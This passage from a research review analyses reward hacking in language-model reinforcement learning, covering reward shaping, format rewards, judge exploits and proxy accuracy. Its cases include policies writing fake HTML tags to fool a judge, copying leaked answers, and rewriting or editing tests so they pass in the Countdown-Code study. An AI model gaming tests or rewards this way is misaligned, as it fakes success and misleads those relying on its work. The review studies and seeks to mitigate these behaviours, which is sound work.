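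They then tested gradient regularisation, without a KL penalty, on general instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat a reference answer.

| Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

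GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so exploits of its preferences wouldn't show up in these figures. In two further repeats at 1.5 billion parameters, gradient regularisation won one and resets won the other, which used the most accurate reward model.

On the summaries, strong gradient regularisation lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's answers below its starting value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. This is the most direct evidence that training can move a policy to where its proxy is more accurate. Whether flatness is the cause is less certain. The theory requires generating new answers after the tiny parameter move, but the experiments reused the old ones. In a comparison with one run per setting, generating new answers lowered the best win rate from 58.4 to 53.0 per cent, possibly because it made the gradient noisier.

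### When format points crowd out correctness

Many maths rewards add points for using a required answer format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Ackermann and colleagues awarded up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format, so a wrong answer in the right format could earn 3 of the 5 points. A 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 per cent accuracy without a penalty, 44.2 per cent with a KL penalty and 56.2 per cent with gradient regularisation, which earned slightly fewer format points. The team had not tuned the strength of either penalty for maths, so the low KL result may partly reflect a poor setting.

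When a reward adds points for format to points for correctness, a policy-gradient update can make a right answer less likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong but perfectly formatted and score 3 points each, while the eighth is right but earns no format points and scores 2. The average is 2.875, so the right answer has a negative advantage and the update lowers its probability. *GDEPO* (2026) gives a general proof that this can happen when a reward adds other terms to correctness.

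*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends rewarding format only when the answer is right. In the example, the seven wrong answers would then get no reward and the right one would have a positive advantage. But a group of eight wrong answers would give no signal, and format rewards can help early in training. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a reward for format alone did as well as a correctness reward for about 15 steps before progress stopped. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that agents trained without a format reward had a format error rate above 20 per cent after 50 updates and completed fewer than 40 per cent of their tasks.

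More elaborate rules can also make training worse. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simply adding points for format often worked best, while a rule allowing fewer than 70 characters after the final answer could make training collapse early. The weight given to format also matters. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025), a model reached 41.7 per cent accuracy with no format reward and did better with some, but too much led it to write simple programs that ran without solving the problem.

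All of this can happen without a narrow peak. Well-formatted wrong answers form a wide region, because changing the reasoning or the final number doesn't affect the format points. The improvement on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that exploits are narrow peaks.

Ackermann and colleagues also describe a kind of hacking on MATH, a harder benchmark. After step 250, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent without regularisation and rose from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent with it. But answering easy questions correctly is part of the intended task, so this looks more like interference between tasks that share parameters than an exploit.

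### A small model and its judge

The clearest exploit appeared when a language model judge replaced the correctness check. The policy had 0.5 billion parameters and the judge had 1.5 billion. The judge was given the right answer and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose steeply while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to write excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded. The gradient norm rose as the reward hacking began.

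Final accuracy was 20.7 per cent without a penalty, 24.2 per cent with the KL penalty and 41.0 per cent with gradient regularisation. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5 per cent and finished at 1.9, 55.5 and 67.8 per cent respectively. Strange brackets that confuse one judge could well be a narrow peak, because a small change might stop them from working. Measuring how the judge's score responds to small changes in the brackets would test this directly.

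### The same policy can be sharp or flat

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raised a more basic objection to drawing any conclusions from sharpness. Rescaling two successive layers can distort plots of a landscape, and it also changes the curvature without changing any output. For networks whose units replace negative inputs with zero, Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp.

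The gradient norm changes as well. In the two-weight network with a target of 1, the pairs a = b = 0.949 and a = 9, b = 0.1 both give an output of 0.9x, and so the same loss, but the gradient norm is 0.13 for the first pair and 0.90 for the second. A penalty on the gradient norm would therefore be larger for the second pair, even though the two networks behave identically.

Some measures of sharpness aren't affected by this kind of rescaling, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that other kinds, such as rescaling each neuron separately, can still change them. The rescaling objection means that exploits don't have to be sharp in parameter space. They may still tend to be sharp among policies that start from the same model and train in the same way, because ordinary training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily. The objection also doesn't affect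 the argument about similar answers, since rescaling doesn't change the answers.

### Does flatness predict generalisation?

The idea that flat regions are good came from supervised learning, where researchers linked flat minima to better performance on new examples. The closest counterpart to an exploit in supervised learning is a network that memorises its training examples without learning the task.

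In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition, a standard setting for grokking. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters. With SAM alone, the networks reached by far the flattest solutions, but none of the 180 runs generalised. Of 200 runs with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, 99 per cent generalised, although their solutions were sharper. When SAM was added to weight decay, the networks generalised up to four times sooner, measured in passes through the data. At least on this task, flat solutions that memorise the training data without generalising are therefore easy to find.

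*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared image classifiers using measures of sharpness designed to ignore layer rescaling. Among networks trained without regularisation, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test performance. But networks trained with weight decay, altered images or SAM often ended up sharper than unregularised ones and still did better on new images. Because SAM is closely related to gradient regularisation, the finding that it can produce sharper solutions also weakens the first step of the argument for gradient regularisation. These results remove the general presumption in favour of flatness, but they don't refute the claim about exploits, because none of the experiments measured the accuracy of a reward model.

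### A leaked answer

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularisation on an exploit that another group had designed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems whose prompts leaked the answer, and measured true reward on problems without the leak.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
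|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Both methods delayed the hacking, but neither prevented it. Copying a leaked answer works on every problem and with almost any wording, so this exploit may be broad. Deng and colleagues did not measure its flatness, however. Their study is preliminary, covers one model and doesn't report how they tuned the two methods. (Ackermann and colleagues first published their paper with "Prevents" in the title and later changed it to "Mitigates", which fits these results better.)

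In the one-parameter policy, a gradient penalty can delay an exploit without stopping it. Let p be the probability of an exploit that earns 1 while everything else earns 0. The gradient is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With γ = 1, the penalty slows the growth of p by about a fifth at p = 0.2 and speeds it up by the same amount at p = 0.8. The penalty would have the same effect on a correct answer with the same reward.

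Deng and colleagues had more success by restricting the direction of the updates. They trained briefly on clean worked examples, found the main directions in which the weights changed, and restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. True reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. This method had an advantage because clean examples contain information about the task that no property of the proxy can provide.

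### The gradient norm as a warning

The gradient norm rose during hacking in the experiment with the small judge, but it also rose after every reference reset, when the policy was improving. In the one-parameter policy, it rises from 0.001 to 0.25 as p goes from 0.001 to 0.5, then falls back to 0.001 at p = 0.999. A rise therefore indicates that behaviour is changing, for better or worse, and a policy that has fully adopted an exploit can have almost no gradient. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the norm could mislead if the proxy has flat but wrong maxima.

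The direction of the gradient may be more informative. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed a gradient for each answer, scaled it to a fixed length and sorted the results into two clusters. Someone then has to inspect 16 examples from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacking, a task done by strong language models in the experiments. On code, the method's F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms) was about 80 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a language model that read the reasoning. On maths problems with leaked answers, the method detected hacking before it became dominant. The method discards the gradient's length, so its success doesn't depend on exploits being steep.

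An engineer could reasonably read some rollouts when the gradient norm jumps. Measuring how reliable this warning is would require counting false alarms across many runs, including runs in which no exploit was available. If the norm jumped just as often in those runs, it would not be a useful warning.

Because Ackermann and colleagues say that hacking is "often" sharp, one broad exploit would not refute their claim. A better test would train many policies from the same model, some with the leak and some without, and compare them at equal proxy reward. The comparison should use small changes to the answers, or a measure of flatness that rescaling can't alter. If the policies that copied the leaked answer were no sharper than the ones that solved the problems, and the same held for other kinds of exploit, the claim would be wrong.

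## Adding reward to escape a plateau, and the exploits this opens

A policy learns nothing from attempts that all earn the same reward. Engineers often deal with this by rewarding partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. The extra reward can get a policy off a plateau, but the policy may earn it without finishing the task.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. Because random steering rarely reaches a distant goal, they rewarded the bicycle for moving towards it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts that the bicycle learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward on every lap without reaching the goal. The same paper describes a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball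 and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

Suppose the bicycle moves on a grid, and the goal is five squares east and five squares north, which is ten steps away. A step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away earns 0. If the bicycle goes east, north, west and south, it returns to where it started, and its distance from the goal changes from 10 to 9, 8, 9 and 10 again. The lap earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. If arriving earns 100, the direct route earns 110. Fifty-five laps earn the same, so circling earns more than the direct route in any attempt longer than 220 steps.

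Discounting later rewards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 50.5. The direct route is worth about 9.6 for progress plus 0.91 times the reward for arriving, so circling is still better if that reward is less than about 45. Even with a larger reward for arriving, training may settle on circling, because a lap gives a reward within two steps and the policy may never have reached the goal.

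### Shaping that cancels around a loop

Charging 1 for each step away from the goal would fix this example, since the lap would then earn 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general form of this remedy. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. It could be minus the distance to the goal, for example. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

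F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, a lap through four squares A, B, C and D adds

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(D) − Φ(C)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(D)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero for any potential and any loop.

If γ is below 1, a single lap doesn't cancel exactly. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −10 at A, the first lap adds about 0.39. However, most terms still cancel over a whole attempt. After T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

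γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, a bicycle that reaches the goal by any route receives 10 in extra reward. A bicycle that circles for ever also receives 10, because γᵀ shrinks to zero, so circling no longer has an advantage.

Under these conditions, shaping changes the average discounted reward of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that adding a reward of any other form can make the best policy a bad one in some task, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task.

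The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the original reward. If a faulty sensor reports that the bicycle has arrived whenever it crashes into a certain post, crashing may be the best policy both before and after shaping.

It also means that shaping leaves the plateau flat, because adding the same constant to every policy's average reward doesn't change the gradient. Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning because many methods don't rely only on the total reward. For example, PPO usually uses a second network to predict future reward and evaluates each step partly by the rewards that follow soon after, so a step towards the goal gets credit at once. GRPO, in its usual form, compares only the total rewards of whole attempts. With γ = 1, shaping adds the same amount to every attempt at a prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

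### Same best policy, different training

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much these differences matter in practice. Their agent had to cross a small grid divided by a wall or a line of lava, each with a single gap. It saw only a small area around itself and received the task reward only at the goal. They trained it with PPO, using ten runs for each kind of added reward. The table gives the average success rate at the end of training for agents with a view of seven by seven squares.

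| Added reward | Wall | Lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Progress in a straight line, no cost for moving away | 0% | 0% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance | 97% | 61% |
| Potential based on the shortest open path | 98% | 93% |

None of the 20 runs with the simple progress reward learned the task, and the trained policies moved in loops in almost every attempt. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earned a discounted reward of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

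Turning the same distance into a potential removed this exploit but didn't speed up learning. A straight line to the goal often runs into the lava, and an agent without shaping failed mainly because it couldn't find the gap. A potential based on the shortest open path, which leads through the gap, did help. The improvement over no shaping was borderline in these runs but clearer when the agent saw only five by five squares. However, the designers needed a complete map to calculate this potential.

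Shaping also made early training more dangerous, with 53 per cent of attempts in the first 500,000 steps ending in lava, compared with about 23 per cent without shaping. The potential has to be zero in the lava, because falling in ends the attempt. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so a step into the lava earns +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards add up to the same total either way, so falling in is never the best policy. For a simulated agent, these falls only waste time, but for a real robot they could be a good reason not to use such a potential.

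With the smaller view, three of ten runs using the shortest-path potential never learned to get past the wall, although all ten runs without shaping did. In the failed runs, an attempt that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that waiting reduced the reward, but two of ten runs still failed, and the failures remain unexplained.

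### Partial credit for programs

A coding model's partial credit is usually the share of tests that its program passes. The model receives this credit once per attempt, so it can't collect more by passing the same test repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can't accumulate through repetition but can still change which behaviour scores best.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to get a language model with 4 billion parameters off a plateau. They gave it puzzles based on the computer game Manufactoria, in which a program steers robots according to the coloured tape they carry. In the main set of puzzles, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language for the study, so the model could not have seen it before. Even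 with 128 attempts per puzzle, the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

The model made no progress when it was trained with GRPO and rewarded only for passing every test. When the reward was the share of tests passed, its score rose at first but levelled off after about 100 updates, and hardly any programs passed every test. Sun and colleagues then took a model warmed up in this way and rewarded it only for passing every test. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1 per cent of its programs did so. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

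The warm-up seems to have made complete solutions just common enough for the strict reward to reinforce them, though it didn't teach the model to solve the puzzles. Each update used 768 attempts, 16 on each of 48 puzzles. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about half of all updates contain a success, which gives a weak but usable signal.

Partial credit could reward a program that ignores its input. Suppose a puzzle has ten tests, and the correct answer in five of them is to accept the robot. A program that accepts every robot passes those five without reading the tape. A genuine attempt with a bug might pass only four, so GRPO would favour the program that accepts everything. Such programs could explain why the score levelled off, although the last errors may have been hard to fix. These programs would earn nothing after training switches to the strict reward.

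Giving partial credit a small weight does little to prevent this exploit on a plateau when training with GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the weight cancels out whenever every attempt fails. Whether passing half the tests earns 0.5 or 0.005, the update towards the program that accepts everything is about the same size. The small weight matters only when a group contains a full solution, which then receives by far the largest advantage, but such groups are rare on a plateau.

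The method doesn't always work. On a harder set of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and levelled off, but no program ever passed every test, so a strict reward had nothing to reinforce.

### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but the differences between scores can be too small to drive learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how this relates to accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that a reward model ranks in the right order. Let V be the variance of the proxy scores among the starting policy's own answers, averaged over the training prompts. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

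V^(−1/3)

This holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the proxy is. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof uses the fact that a small spread of rewards makes the gradient small. It also shows that the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

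A second theorem compares two proxies used to train a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable score for every answer. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. A perfectly accurate proxy, which ranks every pair of answers correctly, might score all the answers the policy commonly produces between 0.500 and 0.501, and use the rest of its range for answers the policy almost never produces. Another proxy might give the best answer a score of 1 and the other 99 answers scores close to zero, in exactly the wrong order. This second proxy ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2 per cent. But the policy can soon learn from it to give the best answer, in a time at most proportional to one divided by that answer's starting probability. With the first proxy, narrowing the range of common scores further can make learning arbitrarily slow.

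GRPO would enlarge the small differences between the common answers' scores when it divides by the scores' standard deviation. It would enlarge errors in the scores just as much, so this is most useful when the scores are nearly free of noise.

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, and then put all the rewards on a common scale. The sixth proxy was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the model's own answers.

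The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate proxy than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, a trained proxy worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. A measure combining variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are rough because there were so few proxies.

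The less accurate proxies did not always keep their advantage. With longer training, the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Razin and colleagues also tested four published reward models on several language models. One reward model gave the highest variance every time and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

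A proxy can sometimes give a signal that is both strong and accurate. Razin and colleagues trained one proxy only on answers from the starting policy and another only on other answers. The first had twice the reward variance (0.63 compared with 0.31) and was more accurate on the policy's answers (66 per cent compared with 59), but it was less accurate on the other answers (63 per cent compared with 76). A proxy like the first may need new training data as the policy changes.

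### Changing the practice instead of the reward

Another way to restore a signal is to keep the reward as strict as before but change what the policy practises on, for example by putting part of a solution into the prompt as a hint. If the hint raises the success rate from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent, the share of groups of 16 attempts with both successes and failures rises from 1.6 per cent to 99.7 per cent.

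However, the updates make right answers more likely when the hint is present, and this improvement has to carry over to prompts without it. A hint that gives away too much also creates a new exploit. If the hint contains the final answer, the model can copy that answer, as in the maths problems with leaked answers. A hint should therefore leave enough work that success still requires the skill the designer wants to teach.

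A curriculum trains a model on easier tasks first. The multiplication experiments by Huang and colleagues showed that the steps between tasks must not be too large, and Sun and colleagues found that the kind of task matters too. They trained a model on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate sets, and finally on the main puzzles. One intermediate set asked for patterns of colours, and the other treated the colours as binary digits and asked whether the resulting number was large enough. The two sets were about equally difficult. The model mastered the main puzzles almost completely after training on the patterns, but its success rate stayed low when it had trained on the numbers instead. The main puzzles also involve recognising patterns, so the first set probably taught a skill they required. It may be hard to find a set that teaches the right skills for a task that nobody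 yet knows how to solve.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau under the strict reward. They stored successful attempts and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump in success came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. This method also requires the model to succeed at least once. In another approach, they showed the model the tests it had failed and let it continue its answer. The jump again came earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the failed tests.

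Novelty search ignores the objective while searching. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in 2011 on deceptive mazes, where the way to the exit first leads away from it. A reward for getting closer to the exit leads a robot into a dead end. *Keeping Your Distance* likewise notes that simple distance rewards leave learning vulnerable to local optima. Novelty search records where earlier robots ended up and favours robots that end up far from those places. Once many robots have ended in the dead end, another one there scores poorly, so the search spreads to other parts of the maze and may eventually find the exit. This works best when there are few enough kinds of behaviour to explore, as in a maze, where a robot can stop in a limited number of places. It works less well when searching for programs, because almost all unusual programs are useless.

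None of these methods repairs a faulty reward, and wider exploration can make it easier for the search to find the fault. Suppose the throwing machine throws at 45 degrees and tries speeds spread evenly between 0 and 17 metres per second. About 1.7 per cent of its throws land in the bin, but about 18 per cent hit the wall hard enough to trip the switch. The search escapes the plateau at 6 metres per second, but most of the successes the switch records are exploits.

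### When the trade can be avoided

Potential-based shaping can strengthen the signal without adding new exploits if the training method uses rewards at each step and the designer has a helpful potential. In the lava grid, designing one required knowing the way through. For a mathematical proof, finding a potential that reliably measured how close an unfinished attempt was to success would mean solving most of the problem.

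If the training method compares only whole attempts, an added reward has to score some failures above others to help a policy off a plateau. While that reward remains in place, it will inevitably favour some policies over others that solve the task more often. Suppose a full solution earns 1 and a partial one earns 0.1 times the share of tests passed. A policy that always passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.09 but never solves the task. A policy that solves it 5 per cent of the time and otherwise passes no tests earns only 0.05 on average. A smaller weight for partial credit would reverse this ranking, but the same problem would remain at lower success rates, which are likely on a plateau.

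The trade can be temporary if a strict and accurate reward is available to take over, as in the Manufactoria experiments. Tests can serve as that reward if they cover the task well. For an essay or a piece of advice, the only available replacement may be another imperfect proxy.

During a warm-up, an engineer can record the strict reward as well as the partial one. If the partial score rises while the strict one stays at zero, the policy may be approaching a solution or collecting partial credit without getting closer to one. Reading a few of the policy's programs is a quick way to find out which is happening before training on the strict reward for hundreds of updates.

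## Do hard tasks make exploits more likely?

A policy on a plateau rarely produces a right answer, so training has few right answers to reinforce. If an exploit earns the same reward and turns up more often, training may reinforce the exploit instead. Hard tasks would then lead to more reward hacking than easy ones. The experiments only partly support this idea.

### A race between right answers and exploits

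The following illustrative model leaves out most of what happens in a real network. On a single prompt, a policy can give a right answer, use an exploit or do something else. Right answers and exploits both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. Each of the three behaviours has its own logit. Let p_c be the probability of a right answer and p_h the probability of an exploit.

The average reward is p_c + p_h. With exact averages, the policy gradient changes each logit at a rate equal to that behaviour's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. The logit for right answers therefore rises at p_c(1 − p_c − p_h), and the logit for exploits at p_h(1 − p_c − p_h). The difference between these two logits is the logarithm of p_c/p_h, so

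d/dt ln(p_c/p_h) = (p_c − p_h)(1 − p_c − p_h)

The second factor is positive as long as some attempts fail, so the sign of the product depends only on which of the two behaviours is more likely. The more likely behaviour then becomes even more likely relative to the other.

Suppose the policy solves a hard task once in 10,000 attempts and exploits it once in 100. Exploits make up half of all attempts after about 54 units of time. By then the probability of a right answer has also risen, from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, because both behaviours gain as failures become rarer. But exploits outnumber right answers by about 1,000 to one, compared with 100 to one at the start. When exploits reach 99 per cent, the probability of a right answer has fallen back to 0.01 per cent. Almost every attempt then earns the full reward, so further training changes the policy very little.

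Now suppose the policy solves an easier task 20 per cent of the time, with the same 1 per cent rate of exploits. Exploits rise only to about 1.3 per cent, then fall to about 0.2 per cent by the time right answers reach 99 per cent.

The same contrast appears in individual groups. With 16 rollouts per group on the hard task, about 15 per cent of groups contain an exploit and about 0.16 per cent contain a right answer. Most groups contain neither, so GRPO learns nothing from them, and nearly all the rest contain an exploit but no right answer. A single exploit in such a group has an advantage of 3.9, which would fall to 1.7 if the group also contained three right answers.

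In this model, a task is hard or easy only relative to how often the exploit appears. A 5 per cent success rate is high enough for the policy to learn the task instead of the exploit if the exploit appears in 1 per cent of attempts, but not if it appears in 10 per cent. If the exploit never appears, a hard task leaves the policy on the plateau.

### Random errors and reliable exploits

A more reassuring analysis seems to point the other way. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied GRPO with a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. They found that the outcome depends on Youden's index, which is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If Y is this index, p the probability of a wrong answer and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, the simplest version of their result is

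dp/dt = −Y p²(1 − p)² / σ

When Y is positive, wrong answers die out, and the checker's errors only slow this down. When Y is negative, wrong answers take over. When Y is zero, training has no consistent direction.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

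| Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Youden's index | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still improved when the checker passed 70 per cent of wrong answers. But the runs were too short to test the theory's prediction that all settings with a positive index would end at the same accuracy.

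These random errors affected every wrong answer equally, so the model could not raise its reward by favouring one kind of wrong answer. An exploit, however, passes every time. In the hard task above, all right answers pass, and so do about 1 per cent of the starting policy's wrong answers, because that is how often it uses the exploit. Youden's index for the starting policy's answers is therefore 0.99, close to that of a perfect checker, yet the exploit still takes over. The index stays positive throughout and falls towards zero only because exploits make up a growing share of the policy's wrong answers.

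Another result from Rad and colleagues applies better to exploits. Among answers that earn equal rewards, the one with the highest starting probability eventually drives out the others. They derived this for several right answers to the same question, but a reliable exploit earns the same reward as a right answer, so the result also applies when the two compete. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the change in both logits by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which one prevails.

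### Countdown puzzles with an editable test

To measure how often models exploit a test instead of solving the task, researchers need tasks where they can count both exploits and right answers exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and another with the test. It returns edited versions of both and earns the proxy reward if the returned test passes. Training also gave a basic reward for format. A separate check against the original puzzle determines the true reward, which training never uses. An attempt counts as reward hacking if it earns the proxy reward but fails this check.

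Eight Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were trained using GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although all eight could have edited the test.

The researchers then gave the models supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Filtering solutions this way is common practice, but it also kept some that had passed by cheating. These made up about 1.2 per cent of the examples, or fewer than 200.

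All the models still had hacking rates close to zero after the supervised phase. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, began to do so within 100 updates. Their hacking rates peaked at 80 to 90 per cent during training and exceeded 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after seeing the same examples, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent.

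To separate the effect of the hacks from that of the rest of the supervised training, Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. They also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were hacks. With 5 per cent, hacking began later than with the larger shares, and in two of the models it also ended lower. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reached about 80 per cent with all three sets.

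These comparisons are good evidence that a small initial tendency to exploit can decide the outcome, as in the three-behaviour model. They changed the models' exposure to exploits but not the puzzles, so they don't test whether harder puzzles have the same effect.

The form of the exploit also depended on the examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test to accept anything, as o4-mini's hacks sometimes did. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle instead. Asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. The larger model gave up on the same puzzle and replaced the test. Neither attempt found the solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10.

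Lowering the exploit's reward also affects whether a model learns the exploit or the real solution first. When Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack, hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell below 20 per cent and the true reward recovered. Such a penalty probably works less well on the hardest puzzles, because when no attempt in a group is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it, just as it cancels a small weight on partial credit.

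### Did the plateau come first?

Khalifa and colleagues report that models "that plateau in true reward pivot to exploitation", which suggests that a plateau leads to hacking. Hacking began around the time the true reward levelled off in the two models that hacked without supervised training, but it began as the true reward dropped in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after supervised training.

The drop in true reward follows partly from the definitions. An attempt that counts as a hack can't also count as a right answer, so if 90 per cent of attempts are hacks, the true reward is at most 10 per cent. A plateau at the onset is ambiguous too. In the three-behaviour model with the hard task, the probability of a right answer stops rising just as exploits reach half of all attempts, and it stops because exploits are taking over. Someone who saw only the two curves could wrongly conclude that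 the policy turned to exploits after getting stuck.

The models whose true reward dropped are also a problem for the simplest version of the argument, because they stopped giving right answers that they had been able to find. The three-behaviour model predicts that right answers win on prompts where they are much likelier than exploits. One possible explanation is that right answers win on easy puzzles and exploits win on hard ones. Replacing the test works on every puzzle, so the habit could spread from the hard puzzles to the easy ones. Hard prompts would then matter even if the average success rate were high. Separate curves for easy and hard puzzles would help to test this.

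Difficulty may also have contributed through the training examples. The o4-mini hacks in those examples came from times when the model could not find a solution. Hard puzzles could therefore have produced the examples of cheating, even if they had no further effect once reinforcement learning began.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the trained models on ordinary programming problems, and the results don't fit a simple link between difficulty and exploits. A second model checked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of these hacks was 17 to 41 per cent on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but only 10 to 14 per cent on the harder LeetCode problems. If exploits had been equally common on both sets, their share should have risen on LeetCode, because honest solutions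 pass less often there. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the exploits were also harder to carry out on LeetCode. A harder problem can make both an honest solution and an exploit less likely, and the effect on the race between them depends on which falls more. This is only indirect evidence about onset, since the models had already learned to hack on the puzzles.

### Predicting the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied what makes hacking start earlier or later. They collected 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems. In most runs, the model could earn full reward by defining its own test function and passing it. In 20 runs, it could instead earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt.

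They defined hacking onset as the first update at which at least half of the sampled attempts were hacks. For runs that never reached this level, they used the last update as the onset. In the test-writing runs, they also counted working programs with a needlessly weak test as hacks. Those programs did the task, so counting only exploits would give a later onset in some runs.

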